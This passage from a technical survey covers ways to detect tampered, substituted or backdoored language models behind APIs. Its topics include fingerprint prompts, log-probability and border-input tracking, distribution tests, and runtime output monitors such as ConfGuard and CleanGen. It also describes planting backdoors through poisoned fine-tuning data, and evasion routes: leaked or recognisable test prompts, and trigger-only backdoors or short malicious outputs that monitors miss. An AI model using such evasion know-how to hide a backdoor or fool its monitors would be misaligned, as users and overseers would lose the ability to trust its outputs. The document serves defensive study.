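Both teams tested the 0.5 and 7 billion weight versions of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples from Alpaca and made poisoned versions by planting a trigger in 500 of the examples. They also quantised the models and swapped one for another. The table shows the range of detection rates across the models.

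| Change | ESF, one prompt | ESF, five prompts | RESF, one prompt | RESF, five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning, all weights | 72–100% | 100% | 75–88% | 99.99–100% |
| Clean fine-tuning, last three layers | 46–95% | 100% | 50–73% | 99.99% |
| Clean fine-tuning, LoRA | 56–80% | 99.8–100% | 32–64% | 97.8–99.99% |
| Poisoning, all weights | 76–100% | 100% | 76–89% | 99.99–100% |
| Poisoning, last three layers | 48–96% | 99.6–100% | 59–74% | 99.99% |
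| Poisoning, LoRA | 63–87% | 99.8–100% | 35–55% | 96.4–99.99% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 43–66% | 99.2–100% | 38–82% | 97.0–99.99% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 56–81% | 99.6–100% | 62–86% | 99.99–100% |
| Replacement by another model | 67–100% | 99.8–100% | 64–93% | 99.99–100% |

A single RESF prompt detected LoRA poisoning less than half the time on four of the five models. ESF did better on all five, even though it uses one answer per prompt and RESF uses up to 100. A check with five prompts therefore takes five queries with ESF and up to 500 with RESF. The comparison is rough, because the teams may have used different training and sampling settings, and Hu and colleagues did not use ESF as a baseline.

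When RESF used the first three tokens of each answer instead of only the first, its detection rate for LoRA poisoning on Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 42% to 69%. RESF has to optimise the prompt again for every extra token, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

RESF also detected tampering after only ten steps of training on poisoned data. Its detection rate was 37.65% with one prompt and 98.80% with five.

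On Qwen2.5-0.5B with LoRA, one RESF prompt flagged 38% of clean fine-tuning cases and 42% of poisoned ones, so an alarm gives almost no information about whether the change was harmful. The check also misses any poisoning that happened before the owner recorded the model's answers.

Neither paper tests an edit as small as PoisonGPT's single altered fact or an attack that flips a few bits. Neither reports whether false alarms occur on a different type of processor or after an honest provider adds its own default instructions. Such instructions could change the next-token distribution in ways that no temperature setting would explain.

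### Combining several alarms

ESF flags a model if any of its prompts raises an alarm. Bai and colleagues tested this rule on a service that samples from the 100 likeliest tokens, so even an intact model can produce tokens outside the recorded 50. They report false-alarm rates of 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five.

Their rule cannot produce those figures. ESF draws the first of the five prompts at random from the same pool as the single prompt, so that prompt alone should cause a false alarm 11.2% of the time. The other four can only add more. If the prompts were independent, the rate would be

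1 − (1 − 0.112)⁵ = 44.8%.

Each figure is an average over 500 trials, too many for chance to explain the difference.

The detection rates from the same test do fit the rule. One prompt detected LoRA poisoning 62.2% of the time, so five independent prompts should detect it 99.2% of the time, and the paper reports 99.0%. For poisoning of the last three layers, the rule gives 96.1% and the paper reports 96.8%. The 2.8% false-alarm rate is therefore probably a misprint or the result of a different calculation. A customer whose provider samples this widely should expect a rate closer to 45%, unless the owner records a longer list of tokens.

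Hu and colleagues never explain how RESF combines the results from several prompts. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, going from one prompt to five cut the false-alarm rate from 1.52% to 0.54% and raised detection of clean LoRA fine-tuning from 37.88% to 98.78%. If RESF flagged a model whenever any one prompt raised an alarm, and the prompts were independent, false alarms would rise to 7.4% and detection would reach only 90.7%. Requiring alarms from several prompts would lower both rates. A test that pooled the answers to all five prompts could reduce false alarms and raise detection, so the reported results are possible, but the description is not detailed enough to reproduce them.

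The sample sizes are unclear too. The paper describes trying 100 prompts ten times each, so the false-alarm rate on one intact model should be a multiple of 0.1%. The reported 1.52% is not, but it equals 1/66 after rounding. Six of the eight single-prompt detection rates for fine-tuning, poisoning and quantisation on the same model are also multiples of 1/66. If the sample size was 66, the false-alarm rate is based on a single alarm, and the true rate could be as high as 8%.

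### Two faulty guarantees

Hu and colleagues support their objective with two mathematical guarantees. One is meant to show that low entropy prevents false alarms. If y* is the intact model's likeliest token and Y is the token it actually produces, the paper states that

Pr(Y ≠ y*) ≤ H/log|V|.

The formula fails for a two-token distribution of 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.325, so with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens the formula gives about 0.027, but the true probability is 0.1.

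The proof assumes that the worst case, for a given entropy, is to spread the remaining probability evenly over all the other tokens. But spreading it out raises the entropy, so at a fixed entropy this case leaves the least probability to spread. The even spread is the extreme case in a different result, Fano's inequality, which *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) sets out. Here it becomes

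H ≤ h(e) + e·log(|V| − 1),

where e is the chance of getting a token other than y*, and h(e) is the entropy of a two-way split between e and 1 − e. Fano's inequality sets a minimum for e, whereas a guarantee against false alarms needs a maximum.

A valid maximum is easy to derive. Let p* be the probability of y*. No token is likelier than y*, so log(1/p(y)) is at least log(1/p*) for every token y, and

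H = Σ p(y) log(1/p(y)) ≥ Σ p(y) log(1/p*) = log(1/p*).

This means that p* ≥ e^(−H), where e is now the base of natural logarithms, and therefore

Pr(Y ≠ y*) = 1 − p* ≤ 1 − e^(−H).

In the example, the bound is 0.28, above the true value of 0.1. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) lists this bound and a tighter one, half the entropy in bits, which gives 0.23.

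Lowering the entropy therefore makes answers steadier, but the owner must lower it much further than the paper implies. To guarantee a rate of 1%, the printed formula allows an entropy of 0.119, while the corrected one allows only 0.010. The error does not undermine the measured false-alarm rates, because RESF's two tests do not raise an alarm every time the model picks a token other than the most likely one.

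The other guarantee concerns detection. Let G be the gradient of p* with respect to the weights, and let η be the size of the weight change Δ. The paper states that a small enough change will lower p* by at least half of η‖G‖. To a first approximation, however, the new probability is

p* + G·Δ,

and G·Δ can lie anywhere between −η‖G‖ and +η‖G‖. The promised drop requires a change that points largely against G. A change at right angles to G has no first-order effect, and a change along G makes the recorded answer more likely.

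In a model with 8 billion weights, a change in a random direction typically has about 1/90,000 of the maximum effect for a change of that size. Fine-tuning does not move weights at random, which may be why the test prompts work as well as they do.

ESF's theory allows for this by averaging over random directions. But it also assumes that any shift in the token scores shifts the probabilities at least proportionally, which fails when one token is almost certain.

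### Leaked and unnatural prompts

An attacker who knows the prompts can search for a harmful weight change that barely alters the model's responses to them. Five prompts, or even several hundred, place few constraints on billions of weights.

Bai and colleagues tested this by giving a simulated attacker half of their prompt pool. The attacker retrained the last three layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B while trying to keep the most likely tokens for those prompts unchanged. As training continued, detection with a single leaked prompt fell to zero, while detection with the prompts that had not leaked fell only slightly.

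A dishonest provider can log every prompt it receives, so the owner should use each prompt in only one check. At five prompts per check, ESF's pool of 500 would last for 100 checks and RESF's pool of 100 for only 20. RESF also sends each prompt up to 100 times, and this repetition could reveal the check to the provider. If the owner does not supply fresh prompts, a customer would need a test that can be built without access to the weights.

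A provider may not need a leak to recognise the test prompts, because they look so odd. Ordinary 20-token passages have a perplexity of about 20 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, while ESF's prompts averaged 5.6 million and RESF's averaged 5,729. A provider could easily pick out such prompts and answer them with the genuine model. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that providers of image classifiers could recognise sensitive inputs, and that disguising these inputs made them less sensitive or harder to generate.

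ESF addresses this by starting from a natural passage and penalising changes to its meaning. This cut the average perplexity to 66, but the detection rate was only 27.6% with one prompt and 93.4% with five. The paper does not state which kind of tampering these rates are for. In its main tests, the detection rate was at least 43.4% with one prompt and at least 99.2% with five.

Both teams also tried hiding the optimised tokens in longer text. RESF splits its 20 tokens into four groups and spaces them through 100 tokens of ordinary instructions, which lowers the average perplexity to 32. Both papers report that the prompts remained effective, but neither gives detection rates for them.

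Averaging perplexity over the whole passage also makes these prompts look more natural than they are. If the surrounding text keeps its usual perplexity of about 22, the 20 inserted tokens must have an average perplexity of about 233 to bring the whole passage to 32. A filter that examined a few tokens at a time might still find the inserted tokens.

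## Detecting a changed model behind an API

Someone with access to the weights has to make sensitive prompts and keep them secret. Most customers have no one to do this for them, but they can still collect answers from an endpoint and test whether they have changed. Comparing new answers with earlier ones from the same endpoint shows whether the service has changed since the first measurement, even if the model is closed. If the developer has published the model's weights, the tester can also run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the endpoint's to check whether the provider is serving the model it advertises.

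### Tracking log-probabilities

Repeating a benchmark is the obvious way to follow an endpoint over time, but it is expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) instead compare features of ordinary text, such as its sentiment and the variety of its words. Their method still needs a lot of text. They generated 2,000 fictional reviews with each OpenAI model they studied, as well as news stories and tweets.

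*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gets much more information from a single token. Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens, usually the top 5 to 20. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token of output and records these log-probabilities.

Random sampling does not affect this test, because the tester reads the probabilities directly. The probabilities still fluctuate because a server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects how the server rounds its calculations. Successive requests may also reach different processors.

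To allow for this, the tester collects N responses in each of two periods and computes

S = (1/m) Σ |ā₁(i) − ā₂(i)|,

where m is the number of different tokens seen, and ā₁(i) and ā₂(i) are token i's average log-probabilities in the two periods. If a token is missing from one response's list, the tester fills in the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.

A permutation test then shows whether S is unusually large. The tester shuffles the responses between the two periods many times and recomputes S after each shuffle. If nothing has changed, the period a response came from makes no difference, so the real S should look like the shuffled ones. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the real S.

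### TinyChange and the live survey

Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark to measure sensitivity. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, training a LoRA adapter, deleting weights or adding random noise, each at several strengths. They applied it to five models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights.

Log-probability tracking had an overall AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test that used 100 algebra questions. AUC is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of the weights, while the algebra test needed a deletion of about 6%. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation.

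At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, monitoring with one round of requests an hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. The experiment's tests used ten responses from each side, so collecting a fresh set at this rate would take ten hours.

LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect with every method. The benchmark uses a very low learning rate, and 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B only about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. An attacker who wanted an adapter to learn a backdoor would probably train harder and change the weights more, so the benchmark may understate how well the method detects malicious adapters.

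Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

The survey used a much stricter rule than the laboratory tests. It reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the survey would almost certainly have missed a single step of fine-tuning. The team also could not confirm what had happened. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

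The method's main limitation is that it needs log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, only 23% of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter. That would raise the cost of hourly monitoring about twelvefold, but it would still be less than $2 a year.

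### Prompts with tied answers

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) present a token-efficient method for detecting a changed model from its returned text alone. The method, black-box border input tracking (B3IT), tracks border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

A tester can find border inputs without the weights by sending many random short prompts, three times each, at a temperature of zero. At this setting a model should always choose its top token, so the tester keeps any prompt that gets more than one answer. Exact ties would be extremely rare if models stored scores with unlimited precision, but with limited precision two nearly equal scores can round to the same number. Small fluctuations on the server can then change which token the model chooses.

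Low temperatures make a prompt very sensitive to weight changes when its top two tokens have tied scores. If a change raises one token's score by δ, that token becomes e^(δ/T) times as likely as the other, where T is the temperature. If δ is 0.01, the split at T = 1 moves from 50–50 to 50.25–49.75, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At T = 0.01 it moves to 73–27, and at T = 0.001 the model almost always chooses the first token. For a prompt without a tie, lowering the temperature hides small changes, because the top token keeps nearly all the probability.

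An unchanged model also gives varying answers to a border input, so B3IT first records 50 answers to each of five border inputs. At each later check, it collects three answers per input and compares them with the recorded ones using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequencies.

When a prompt is evenly split between two tokens, three answers from an unchanged model agree by chance a quarter of the time. The distance is then 0.5, the same as if the model had changed to always return one of the tokens. If the prompts are independent, all five will do this in only about one check in 1,000.

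On nine models with up to 9 billion weights, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

With 1,000 candidate prompts, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes occurred, according to Together AI's changelog, because the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion.

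Because the ties depend on rounding, new hardware or software could break them as easily as new weights could. Customers may want to know about such changes anyway. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Comparing an endpoint with published weights

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the standard way to compare an endpoint with an open-weight model. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

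The difficulty is that a model can write so many different answers that the tester may never see the same one twice. Gao and colleagues therefore measure how similar the answers are. Let k be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are answers from the trusted copy, z and z′ are answers from the endpoint, and E means the average. Suppose that two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but an answer from each source match at only nine. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources run the same model in the same way, it is zero apart from chance.

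With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised and watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It could also detect fine-tuning on material unrelated to the prompts. When a model had been trained on computer code for 42 steps, the test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and flagged 11 as differing from the genuine models. No audit cost more than a dollar. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B were about as far from the genuine model's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's. But they also varied less than expected, so a different sampling setting might explain at least part of the difference.

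MMD needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider might notice the repetition. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the endpoint only once and generate 100 answers to it locally. Their test, RUT, works like this:

1. The trusted copy scores every answer. At each position it ranks all the tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' ranks.
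2. The tester computes r, the share of local answers with a lower score than the endpoint's answer, and breaks ties at random.
3. The tester repeats this for 100 prompts and checks whether the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the models are the same, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones. If the endpoint runs a model that often picks tokens the trusted copy considers unlikely, the values of r gather near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness by comparing the sorted values with evenly spaced ones:

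ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ (r₍ᵢ₎ − (2i − 1)/(2n))².

Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's detection rate over every share of replaced answers, from none to all. For 4-bit copies of three models, RUT averaged 39% to 64%, compared with 21% to 63% for MMD. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, both tests averaged less than 10%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. RUT did much better at detecting hidden instructions that made the model ignore its safety training, averaging 86% to 90%.

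RUT was also less easily misled by formatting. It flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint in only 19% of trials, while MMD flagged it in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, MMD's rate fell to 21%.

### Differences between honest providers

The null hypothesis of both tests is that the endpoint and the trusted copy produce exactly the same distribution, a standard few honest providers meet. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and found differences in 14, which they attribute to quantisation and low-level software. The 2025 audit *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* compared commercial services with local copies on 100 prompts, always selecting the most likely token, and found no exact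 matches.

Software alone can substantially change a model's scores. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on the same kind of processor, without random sampling, and changed only the inference engine (the program that runs the model). The largest gap in the main experiments was for a small version of DeepSeek R1, which scored 78.5% on school maths problems with the reference engine and 61.9% with another, Ollama. The two engines gave different answers to 27% of the questions. Qwen3 4B's scores on the same problems stayed within 0.4 percentage points across all the engines.

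Providers may also add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message. *AgentProv* (2026) looked for added prompts by comparing the number of input tokens a service reported with the number the user's message should have needed. Nine of 75 open-weight endpoints reported a constant surplus, which suggests hidden text.

These providers may still pass a small test, but a tester who collects enough answers will flag almost all of them. The differences are real, but they are not evidence that a provider has swapped the model.

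Gao and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by accepting the model at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision as a reference. Their test raises an alarm only if the endpoint differs from both. This keeps false alarms within the limit for either precision, but makes other changes harder to detect. Accepting more engines, settings and system prompts would make those changes even harder to detect.

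### When only some answers come from another model

A provider could save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose a test gives each answer a score, and the two models' average scores differ by d. If a fraction q of the answers comes from the substitute, the endpoint's average shifts by only qd. With n answers whose scores have standard deviation σ, the average varies by chance by about σ/√n. To detect the shift, the tester needs qd to be some multiple c of this chance variation:

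qd = cσ/√n, so n = (cσ/qd)².

The required number of answers is therefore proportional to 1/q². Detecting a substitute that serves a tenth of requests takes 100 times as many answers as detecting one that serves all of them.

The same rule applies to MMD. When a fraction q of the answers come from another model, MMD falls to q² times its full value, while its chance variation shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. In the 2025 audit, an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-weight Llama model was detectable when it answered every request. When it answered 20% of them, the detection rate fell to about 5%, no higher than the false-alarm rate.

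A test can do better by looking at individual answers. A substitute will sometimes write something that the advertised model would hardly ever write, and a few such answers can be strong evidence even if they barely move the average. Let a be the share of genuine answers that look this odd, and b the share of the substitute's. The expected number of odd answers is

n[(1 − q)a + qb].

If a is close to zero, the tester mainly has to wait for a few odd answers, each of which takes about 1/(qb) requests. The number of requests therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/q.

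The table compares the two approaches in a made-up case, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and a detection rate of 90%. The genuine and substitute models' average scores differ by half a standard deviation, and 0.1% of the genuine model's answers look odd, compared with 30% of the substitute's.

| Share of answers replaced | Requests to detect a shift in the average | Requests to detect extra odd answers |
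|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34 | 7 |
| 10% | 3,400 | 125 |
| 1% | 340,000 | 2,300 |

The last column grows faster than 1/q because the tester has to raise the threshold to allow for the genuine model's odd answers. If the genuine model's odd answers far outnumbered the substitute's, the 1/q² rule would apply again.

The same count can be used to estimate the share of traffic the provider has diverted. If a fraction f of the answers looks odd, the estimate is (f − a)/(b − a). IRIS, the method of Zhang and colleagues, applies this to requests for random numbers and strings, because each model's answers to such requests have their own biases. With 30% of requests diverted, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, at a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. For substitutes profiled in advance, it estimated the diverted share to within four percentage points. These results cover only pairs of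 models that IRIS could tell apart in a preliminary trial.

### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (October 2026) combines a count of odd answers with an allowance for honest differences. The tester runs the advertised model over each answer that the endpoint returned and computes

z(T) = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²).

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. Hₜ and σₜ² are the expected mean and variance of the surprisal at temperature T. A high z means the answer contains more unlikely tokens than the model would normally choose.

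The tester then picks the single temperature that brings the sum of all the z scores closest to zero. This corrects for most legitimate changes in settings, because they tend to shift every answer together. A substitute model's answers usually remain odd at any temperature, so the tester finally counts the answers with z above 3.

The tester sets the threshold by simulating honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations, which vary in temperature, repetition penalty, precision and system prompt. The threshold is the highest 95th percentile of the count across these configurations. For 200 answers, it was between five and eight. Genuine answers therefore look odd often enough that API-TAIL does not achieve the full advantage of the ideal case.

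Of the 26 honest endpoints in the study, 17 served Qwen3.8-27B and nine served Gemma-4-31B. Short answers had up to 30 tokens and long ones up to 400. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, on a Gemma endpoint that gave long answers, and no endpoint exceeded 3.5% on short ones. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the median detection rate was 99%, but closely related substitutes were often harder to detect. The table gives some detection rates for 200 requests.

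| Advertised model and substitute | Answers | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
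| Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Long | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The third and fourth rows use the same substitute model from two different services, but their detection rates are very different, so much of what the test detected in the third row may come from how that provider ran the model. The experiments were also simulations that mixed real answers from the substitutes with answers generated locally by the advertised model under default settings. A provider with unusual settings might be easier or harder to catch.

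API-TAIL's results depend heavily on the range of accepted configurations. When the range left out repetition and presence penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits of short answers. It flagged another endpoint, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits of short answers and 99% of audits of long ones. Nobody had secretly replaced that model, but its answers differed from those customers would get by running it themselves.

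The older tests failed when they had to allow for so many configurations. The API-TAIL paper adapted MMD and RUT to accept the same range of honest settings, and neither detected the main substitutes when these answered 10% of requests and the answers were short. Each API-TAIL audit requires the advertised model's weights, two to eight minutes of processor time and less than $0.16 in fees.

*KBF* (2026) instead uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints. With so few genuine endpoints, however, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

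### What providers can hide

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* examined how well several kinds of test work when a provider is uncooperative, with mostly discouraging results.

| Test | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|
| A classifier trained to recognise models by their style | About 50% accurate at distinguishing 8-bit copies from the originals, the same as guessing |
| Asking the model what it is | At best reveals the model's family and developer, and system prompts can change the answer |
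| Benchmark scores | Barely distinguish 8-bit copies, and become ambiguous if the provider hides the temperature |
| MMD | Loses power when the provider replaces only some answers |
| Log-probabilities | Strongest signal, but only if the provider returns them |

Four of the 11 providers that the audit surveyed in March 2025 returned no log-probabilities. A customer who does not know the temperature cannot tell whether a low benchmark score comes from a weaker model or a high temperature.

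A more serious problem, as with sensitive prompts, is that a provider may use the genuine model only for test requests. Tests that use fixed, well-known questions are the most vulnerable. Log-probability tracking and B3IT also repeat short, unusual prompts, so they are better suited to finding faults and unannounced updates than to catching a provider that is trying to evade detection. RUT and API-TAIL can use ordinary conversations, which are harder to recognize as tests, but Zhu and colleagues did not test RUT against a provider that knew exactly how it worked.

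The audit concludes that no software-only test is reliable against a determined provider, and favours hardware attestation, which does not depend on interpreting the model's answers.

### Changes and backdoors

These tests could detect a backdoor added after the first measurement, even if the tester doesn't know its trigger. Fine-tuning on one subject usually shifts a model's answers on others too, so training in a backdoor might well change its response to "x" or break a tie. How reliably this happens is unknown, because TinyChange has no backdoored versions. An attack that alters only a few weights might change the outputs too little to detect.

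An alarm also gives very little indication of whether the change is harmful. In 2025, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times. The company blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. A test for changes could have given the same result each time. Since providers make routine changes far more often than attackers insert backdoors, a customer should first ask the provider what has changed, then test the new version for the behaviour they are worried about.

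Tracking an endpoint over time will not reveal a backdoor that was there before the first measurement. Every set of answers, including the first, comes from the poisoned model. The null hypothesis that nothing has changed is therefore true, and the endpoint looks stable however sensitive the test is. The test might raise an alarm later, when the provider finds the backdoor and removes it.

Comparing the endpoint with published weights can expose a backdoor that the provider added, no matter how early, but not one already in the published model. The comparison works only if the backdoor affects ordinary answers.

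A backdoor that the provider added may leave ordinary answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues allow the substituted share q to depend on the prompt. If an altered model answers only prompts that contain a trigger, q is zero for every prompt a tester is likely to send, and no number of such prompts will reveal the difference.

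## Monitoring output for signs of a backdoor

Even if no tester ever sends a backdoor's trigger, someone has to send it before the backdoor can do any harm. A runtime monitor, which inspects a model while it serves requests, can therefore catch behaviour that no test prompt revealed. The simplest monitors look only at the output, meaning the tokens the model writes and the probabilities it gives them. (Others read the model's internal activations.)

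Output monitoring usually can't detect a backdoor until someone sends the trigger, because the model's answers contain none of the attacker's text before then. A month without alarms may mean only that nobody sent the trigger.

When the trigger appears in the input, the model might write a fixed command, a wrong label, gibberish or a harmful answer in new wording. The operator doesn't know which to expect, so checking output against a list of forbidden phrases is not enough.

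### Answers that are too predictable

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, look for answers that the model writes with too much certainty. An attacker who wants a fixed output puts the same text into every poisoned example. If there are D training examples, a share λ of them is poisoned and training makes E passes over the data, the model trains on the target text

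D × E × λ

times. With 10,000 examples, three passes and 10% poisoning, that is 3,000 times, compared with three times for each ordinary answer. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that 359 repetitions can make a model very likely to reproduce a text.

Once a poisoned model begins its target text, it should assign nearly all the probability to one token at each step, which Wang and colleagues call "sequence lock". In ordinary writing, by contrast, there are many points where several words could reasonably come next.

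ConfGuard looks for a long run without a branch point:

1. At each step, it reads the probability of the model's most likely token.
2. If the probability is above 0.99, it adds one to a counter.
3. If not, it resets the counter to zero.
4. When the counter exceeds 10, it stops the answer and raises an alarm.

Here is how the counter would behave on two made-up answers:

| Token | Ordinary answer | Counter | Triggered answer | Counter |
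|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0 | 0.930 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 1 | 0.996 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 2 | 0.999 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.995 | 3 | 0.998 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.580 | 0 | 0.999 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.997 | 5 |
| 7 | 0.910 | 0 | 0.999 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.999 | 7 |
| 9 | 0.996 | 2 | 0.994 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.999 | 9 |
| 11 | 0.992 | 1 | 0.998 | 10 |
| 12 | 0.999 | 2 | 0.999 | 11, alarm |

A single probability of 0.98 at token 9 would have reset the second counter and prevented the alarm. This strictness reduces false alarms. When Wang and colleagues instead tested the combined probability of the tokens in the window, false alarms on general conversation rose from 5.3% to 11.3%, while the detection rate stayed almost the same. Several near-certain tokens can hide a branch point in a combined measure.

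If the service adjusts the probabilities for temperature before reporting them, a low temperature will push more ordinary tokens above 0.99. In the experiments, the model always output the most likely token.

The model has written at least 11 tokens before the monitor raises an alarm, so if a program will execute the output, the operator should hold it back until the check has finished.

### ConfGuard's results

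Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, poisoning 10% of the training examples. They used five kinds of trigger: rare nonsense words, an unusual sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. The trigger was meant to make the model output a command to download and run a script, the code for a hidden web button, or an invitation to click a link. The table gives detection and false-alarm rates for the script command, averaged over the five triggers.

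| Model | Social questions (SIQA) | General conversation (UltraChat) | Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4%, 1.7% | 99.3%, 5.3% | 97.0%, 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7%, 1.4% | 98.8%, 6.0% | 94.1%, 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 99.8%, 9.4% | 99.7%, 3.8% | 97.7%, 8.7% |

The check added almost no delay. An average answer took 5.44 seconds with it and 5.42 without it, and it used no extra memory.

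The averages include some poor results. The detection rate was 83% for one combination of model, trigger and target, and the false-alarm rate reached 60% for another. The detection rates also count only answers that contained the attacker's complete text, so they don't measure how well ConfGuard detects a backdoor that produces only part of it.

False alarms could be much more common in normal use, because the experiments stopped every answer after 50 tokens. If each stretch of 50 tokens had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an answer of 500 tokens would have a 40% chance. The two sets of questions are an even easier test, since the model learned to reply with "The answer is" and the chosen option, and a reply with fewer than 11 tokens cannot raise an alarm.

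That limit also lets short malicious answers through. Lelle's poisoned adapter only had to label an attack as benign, which takes a few tokens at most. Lelle also poisoned only 4% of the examples. On CommonsenseQA, ConfGuard's detection rate was low when the poisoned share was small and approached 100% only at a share of about 15%. On the other two datasets, the rate stayed close to 100% at every share tested.

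Wang and colleagues suggest that customers could run ConfGuard themselves, since it needs only the probability of the top token. But many services don't return probabilities, and a provider who had planted the backdoor could falsify them.

### Checking each token against a second model

A token can be nearly certain because of grammar, because of the subject, or because a trigger has fired. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, introduced a way to separate these causes with a second model that doesn't have the same backdoor. For each token x that the suspect model chooses, CleanGen computes

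s = P(x) / P_ref(x),

where P is the suspect model's probability for the token and P_ref is the second model's. If s is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and uses the second model's choice.

Suppose the suspect model gives the first token of a malicious command a probability of 0.98, and the second model gives it 0.001. The score is 980, so CleanGen replaces the token. If the probabilities were 0.98 and 0.90, the score would be about 1.1. Since the suspect model's probability can't exceed 1, CleanGen never replaces a token that the second model gives a probability above 5%.

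To save time, the suspect model drafts four tokens and the second model scores them all in one pass. If the third token is suspicious, CleanGen keeps the first two, replaces the third and discards the fourth. Let k be the number of drafted tokens and q the chance that any one of them is suspicious. If a pass through either model takes the same time, the cost per finished token, relative to normal generation, is

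(k + 1)q / (1 − (1 − q)^k).

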